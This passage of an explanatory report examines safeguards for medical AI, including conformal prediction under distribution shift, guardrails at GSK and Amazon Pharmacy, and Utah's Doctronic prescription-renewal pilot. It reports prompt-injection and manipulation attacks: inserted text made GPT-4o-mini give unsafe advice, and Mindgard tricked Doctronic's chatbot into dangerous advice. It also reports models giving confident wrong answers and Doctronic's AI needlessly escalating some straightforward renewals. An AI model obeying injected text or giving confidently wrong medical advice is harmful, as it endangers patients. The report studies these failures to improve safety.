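Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but in that test the researchers had created the shift themselves and knew the correct weights.

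A hospital would have to estimate the weights from a large number of new inputs, though it wouldn't need to know the patients' diagnoses. The method assumes that each diagnosis is as likely for a given input as it was before, which was not true after the switch to newer troponin tests. It can't correct for a new disease with no calibration cases, because there are no cases to weight more heavily. If an attacker is choosing the inputs, nobody knows how often each one will occur.

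Later methods relax some of these requirements. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which subgroup an input belongs to, and *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) weights past questions by their similarity to the new ones. The second method improved coverage on a general knowledge benchmark, which is weak evidence that it would do so in clinical use.

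Real shifts can be far worse than the example. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney-disease risk models on a new population. Coverage was 22% to 25%, against a target of 90%. One model gave a single answer for 99% of the patients, so about three-quarters of these patients would have received a wrong answer with no flag.

The paper recommends watching for a fall in coverage as an immediate sign of a shift. But a hospital can calculate coverage only once it knows the correct diagnoses, so this check is useful only after the fact. Tests on inputs alone are faster but less informative. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of general prediction tasks during COVID-19, coverage after the shift ranged from 12% to 100%. Two drift tests detected a shift in every task but could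 not distinguish the disastrous cases from the harmless ones.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage also failed on tissue images from a new setting. It proposes collecting new calibration cases there. This is probably the most dependable fix for a hospital that can afford expert labeling, but the hospital would have to repeat it after the next change.

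### Drug-safety reports at GSK

Some developers combine uncertainty flags with fixed checks. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built for the drug company GSK. A language model turns Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English summaries for safety specialists. Experts found drug-name errors in 59% of 210 summaries.

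The system has three guardrails. Before translation, the software computes a distance score between the document and past reports, and can reject or flag anything that does not look like one. After translation, a fixed check flags any drug name that appears in only one of the two texts. The software also highlights words where the model's probabilities were spread over many alternatives, so that reviewers can concentrate on them.

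The fixed check caught every invented drug name in a random sample of 20 cases, but even if all 20 had contained an invented name, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%. The check missed some misspelt names, for instance when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same summary. A similar check on side effects left many terms unmatched even in human translations, so it would produce many false alarms.

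The distance score had an AUROC of 0.80 in a test with 25 unsuitable documents, including Wikipedia articles and fake case reports. For the word-level flag, average uncertainty was higher in the more accurate summaries, so a reviewer who started with the most uncertain summaries would have tended to check the more accurate ones first. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more confident about the cases it was likely to get wrong. They still consider the uncertainty score a useful, if subtle, signal, but their only evidence for the highlighting is a single worked example. They did not test whether the complete system reduced errors in live use.

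### Medication directions at Amazon Pharmacy

In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured live results for MEDIC, a system that helps Amazon Pharmacy technicians turn a prescriber's notes into clear directions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A pharmacist then checks the technician's entry. An error that the pharmacist catches and sends back is called a "near miss".

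MEDIC first standardises the notes with fixed rules. A small language model then picks out the components, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency, and the software assembles them into a sentence with the help of a drug catalogue. It withholds the suggestion if:

- a component conflicts with the catalogue
- a component has more than one value
- there is a dose but no verb, where the drug requires one
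- the frequency is missing
- the dose is missing for a tablet or capsule

These are fixed checks with no confidence score, but like an uncertainty flag, they leave difficult cases to the technician. They withheld about 20% of suggestions, a figure the team rounded to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality.

The team compared MEDIC with a larger language model, trained on 1.5 million examples, on 1,200 past prescriptions. The larger model's suggestions would have caused 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC's overall (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), but 0.58 times as many on the prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC's advantage therefore came from withholding suggestions in difficult cases. The larger model produced directions for these cases too, with confidence scores that Pais and colleagues call "misleadingly high".

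This comparison somewhat favors MEDIC because it counts a withheld suggestion as no error. In practice, a technician has to write those directions and may make a mistake.

When the pharmacy started using MEDIC, near misses related to directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%) compared with its previous software. Pais and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a before-and-after study. It is also unclear how much of the drop came from the five checks and how much from better suggestions. MEDIC handles only electronic prescriptions with a single line of directions. These make up over 98% of the pharmacy's prescriptions, but the more complex ones that MEDIC doesn't handle carry a greater risk.

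MEDIC also compares the technician's text with the original prescription. It flagged 95.1% of known past errors, but the test contained only errors, so it could not measure false alarms. Its performance in live use differed, which the team attributes to human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

Uncertainty flags fail if the model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 methods for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, using 14 medical image datasets. They trained models to classify cells, surgical instruments and brain scans, then added related but unfamiliar images, such as other tumour types, other operations and brains damaged by strokes. The table gives the AUROC for three of the methods.

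| Method | Cells | Surgical instruments | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Distance, using the model's late features | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Distance, using features from several layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The model's own probability was little better than guessing at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. When the instrument model labelled a familiar image "grasper", its average probability was 79%. On images from robotic surgery on pigs, which contained different instruments, its average probability for the same label was 94%. A flag for low confidence would have rated these unfamiliar images as safer.

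Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the best distance method's near-perfect results may be misleading. The method's performance depended heavily on changes of scanner or staining, and it did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and hospital. It might therefore flag every image from a new scanner, including those the model reads correctly, and miss a new disease in images from the old one.

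Other experiments show that a model's confidence becomes less useful as the shift grows. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested models that decline to answer when their confidence is low, including on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift increased, the models became "over-confidently wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same problem in models that analyse satellite images. Setting aside the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on normal data, but the benefit fell to zero under severe shifts. For the most overconfident models, the remaining answers were less accurate than the full set.

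Language models can have this problem even without unfamiliar images. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on 500 medical questions with uncertain or missing information. When the correct answer was not among the options, some models declined to answer, while others kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. In the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots that missed psychiatric emergencies also reported high confidence every time.

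But confidence scores do not always fail. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) blurred and degraded images until a program that outlines structures was nearly useless. Its overlap with the correct outline fell from 0.764 to 0.186 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the AUROC of its uncertainty score fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. Escalating the most uncertain parts still gave limited help, because by then the program was wrong about most of the image.

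Detectors can also do very well on a narrow task. In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) built one to find side-view chest X-rays among the front views that a program is meant to receive. It was 97.5% accurate and raised no false alarms. Hospitals do mix up these views, so the detector is useful, but a side view differs from a front view much more than one lung disease differs from another.

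Hostile text may also escape flagging. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, inserted text made GPT-4o-mini's advice unsafe every time, so repeated answers would probably have agreed and raised no flag. A distance score might catch inserted text that looks unlike ordinary messages, but an attacker can imitate ordinary messages. A fixed check against a list of drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy is a better defence where it applies, because it does not depend on the model's confidence.

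### The work of reviewing flags

A flag only helps if the reviewer then corrects the error. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Clinicians have to review 1,350 answers, of which 400 are wrong. At two minutes each, this takes 45 hours.

If the reviewers correct 90% of the errors they see, 140 of the original 500 wrong answers still reach patients. If they approve most answers by habit and correct only half of the errors, 300 reach patients. Improving the flag to catch 90% of wrong answers would lower that 300 only to 275, while making the reviewers more careful could lower it by more than 150. The reviewers' workload can also rise when the patient population changes, since a distance score may flag almost everyone from a new clinic.

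The Amazon results are only indirect evidence about approval by habit. After Amazon introduced MEDIC, technicians adopted suggestions 28.5% more often and made 44.3% fewer edits to those they adopted. This could be because the suggestions were better or because technicians had stopped reading them carefully. The fall in near misses favours the first explanation. However, a near miss is an error that a pharmacist catches, so the count would also fall if pharmacists began to approve directions too readily.

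Quick approval can be reasonable, as most overrides of interaction alerts at the teaching hospital described earlier seem to have been. Software can also help reviewers find more errors. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study in which pharmacists working with a language model detected 1.5 times as many serious harms as pharmacists working alone. That study tested help with the review itself, not flags that determine which cases a pharmacist sees.

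Hakim and colleagues also warn that a specialist who corrects an invented drug name during review may later misremember the name as part of the original report. They therefore prefer to remove the most dangerous errors before anyone reads the text, if a fixed check can identify those errors.

A hospital or pharmacy could test how carefully its staff review flagged cases by adding some invented cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. The Leapfrog test checks software in a similar way. The invented cases would have to be removed before they reached a patient. Adding some unflagged answers to the queue would also show how many errors the flag misses, and would give reviewers less reason to assume that an answer without a flag is safe.

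## A field case: the drug list and physician review in Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic could renew certain prescriptions for patients in the state, a task that state law normally reserves for licensed clinicians. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company if it followed a contract with safety and privacy terms. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot combines a list of allowed drugs, automatic escalation and review by physicians.

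### From request to renewal

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the pilot's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software reads the drug and dose, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that shares pharmacies' dispensing records. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent changes in health and whether the drug is still working. It then decides whether to propose a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

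The system can't start a new drug or change a dose. Its allowlist contains about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions, and excludes controlled substances. The system must escalate a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose, other information conflicts, or the case is too complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

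| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients averages 1.3 per drug. Most patients will probably be taking the common drugs, so some of the others may get no review at all in phase 1. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, describes a stricter test in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement's figure of 250 refers to patients. The agreement also lists measures of success, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

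Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions, so the result is weak evidence about how the AI would perform in the pilot.

### What Mindgard tested

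In March 2026, the security firm Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's chatbot into giving false and dangerous medical advice. Mindgard sells tools that find such weaknesses, so it had a commercial interest in publicising the result. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* notes that Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, whereas the renewal system operates under the state's agreement.

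Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied for the company in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that the Utah system is built differently. He said it identifies the drugs from the patient's records, can renew only existing prescriptions, and checks doses against outside databases. A user might persuade the chatbot to promise a forbidden drug, but that would not produce a prescription.

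The state largely agreed. In its status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged potential vulnerabilities to hostile use but judged that the guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to "typical users". It added that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

Mindgard therefore showed that the public chatbot could produce dangerous text, but not that anyone could get a dangerous prescription from the renewal system. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that the firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed. The reassurances about the renewal system come from the chatbot's developer and the state, not from an independent test.

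Pavelle's argument is convincing for the choice of drug. Checking a drug code against a list doesn't depend on judging free text, so if the software works as he describes, no conversation can add a drug to the list. The argument is weaker for the patient's condition, because information about new symptoms comes largely from the conversation. A patient who hides a side effect could get a renewal of a listed drug that is no longer safe for them. Axios also reports that a malicious user could influence refill recommendations or medical summaries within a session. A physician who relied on an incorrect summary might approve an unsafe renewal.

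Pavelle doubts that many people would try to trick the system into giving them the wrong dose of a listed drug, since he knows of no large black market for statins. This is reasonable for most of the list, but the version attached to the signed agreement also includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. Patients may also hide symptoms for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding an appointment.

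### Gaps in the dispensing record

Some of the pilot's critics worried more about the drugs on the list than about hostile users. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme. They objected that nobody had consulted the board, and some members had concerns about specific drugs, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that a physician reviewed every renewal, but that requirement applies in full only to phase 1.

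About two weeks later, in a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed the concerns about particular drugs and compared the Surescripts record with a full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, or recent diagnoses such as kidney disease. It may also list a prescription as active after a hospital has stopped the drug. The AI can ask patients about all of this, but they may not know the answers.

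The escalation rules only partly solve this problem. Conflicting information triggers an escalation, but a missing kidney test doesn't conflict with anything, so it may go unnoticed, like the missing potassium result described earlier.

The office proposed changes for several drugs that were already on the list.

| Drug | Main use | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
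| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Preventing blood clots | Before each refill, ask about bleeding and other warning signs, and escalate if the patient reports any; require current laboratory results and regular physician visits |
| Prednisone, methylprednisolone (steroids) | Inflammation | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
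| Chlorthalidone (a diuretic) | High blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

A missing laboratory result would then hold up renewal of the drugs that prevent clots, even if the AI didn't notice that the result was missing.

Flecainide can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, particularly in people with damaged hearts. It had still passed Doctronic's internal review and a second review by several Utah physicians and pharmacists, who had removed other drugs before the launch. A short list is easy to inspect and correct, but experts can still disagree or make mistakes about individual drugs.

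The office did not require access to each patient's full health record. It argued that the extra safety would be modest, because the list already excluded the drugs for which such a record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This conflicts with other parts of the memorandum, where the office proposed laboratory tests for four drugs on the list and named kidney function as relevant to a fifth, the diabetes drug metformin.

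Its concern about access to care is more persuasive. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and that it document why any patients decline.

The office also pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation or a full health record. But it conceded that this did not fully defend the pilot. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person, and changes in a patient's health over time matter most in chronic illness.

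### The five-month figures

Later in May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them as percentages, quoting the state's data sheet. The figures below restate them per 100 cases.

| AI's decision | Physician's judgement | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Propose renewal (72) | Renewal appropriate | 65.5 |
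| Propose renewal (72) | More information needed | 6.5 |
| Escalate (28) | Escalation appropriate | 19.3 |
| Escalate (28) | Escalation overcautious | 8.7 |

Physicians therefore accepted 91% of the proposed renewals. But the AI missed about 25% of the doubtful cases. Physicians thought that about 26 of the 100 cases needed more information or a physician's attention, and the AI escalated about 19 of these and proposed renewals for the other 6 or 7. It also escalated roughly 9 of the 74 cases that physicians considered straightforward, a false alarm rate of about 12%. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

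A request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have harmed the patient. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate." However, physicians had checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

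TechTarget gives no total number of cases, so the precision of these figures is hard to judge. If there were 250 cases, the AI would have proposed 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the share that needed more information would run from about 5% to 14%.

A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient taking apixaban has had black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, but the AI doesn't ask about bleeding. The physician sees no mention of it and may approve the renewal, which then counts as agreement with the AI. The 25% miss rate therefore covers only problems that physicians could recognise from the AI's information. To find the others, the state could have a second clinician interview a sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes, or check a sample of decisions against full health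 records.

MedCity News points out that the physicians who review the renewals are also Doctronic employees. If some of them approve proposals out of habit, the true miss rate is even higher.

The consequences of a miss will change as physicians review less. At the same rates, the AI would propose 720 renewals from 1,000 requests, and a physician would have wanted more information for about 65 of them. In phase 1, the physician can ask for it before the patient gets the drug. In phase 2, the physician would find the problem only after the AI had issued the renewal. In phase 3, physicians would review a random sample of 5–10%, which would include only about three to seven of the 65.

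The mix of patients may change too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that people who choose the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. If the first users are healthier than later ones, early results will make the system look safer than it will be for later users.

### The pilot since October 2026

In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal that Doctronic's AI proposed, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. The report doesn't name them, though flecainide is an obvious candidate.

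Utah has approved similar systems from other companies. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots that the state announced on 5 October. In one, August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, and prescribers will at first review each refill in advance. August AI also checks requests against Surescripts, so missing laboratory results and diagnoses could be a problem there too.

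Another company, Nolla Health, uses AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Its list contains only eight drugs, all topical, so a wrong choice is likely to do less harm than a wrong heart drug. Physicians will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out. They will then check at least 10% each month.

Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state also plans to use third-party evaluators for its pilots, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). This should make the reviews more independent than Doctronic's, but the evaluators will need access to patients or their full records to find out what the AI failed to ask.
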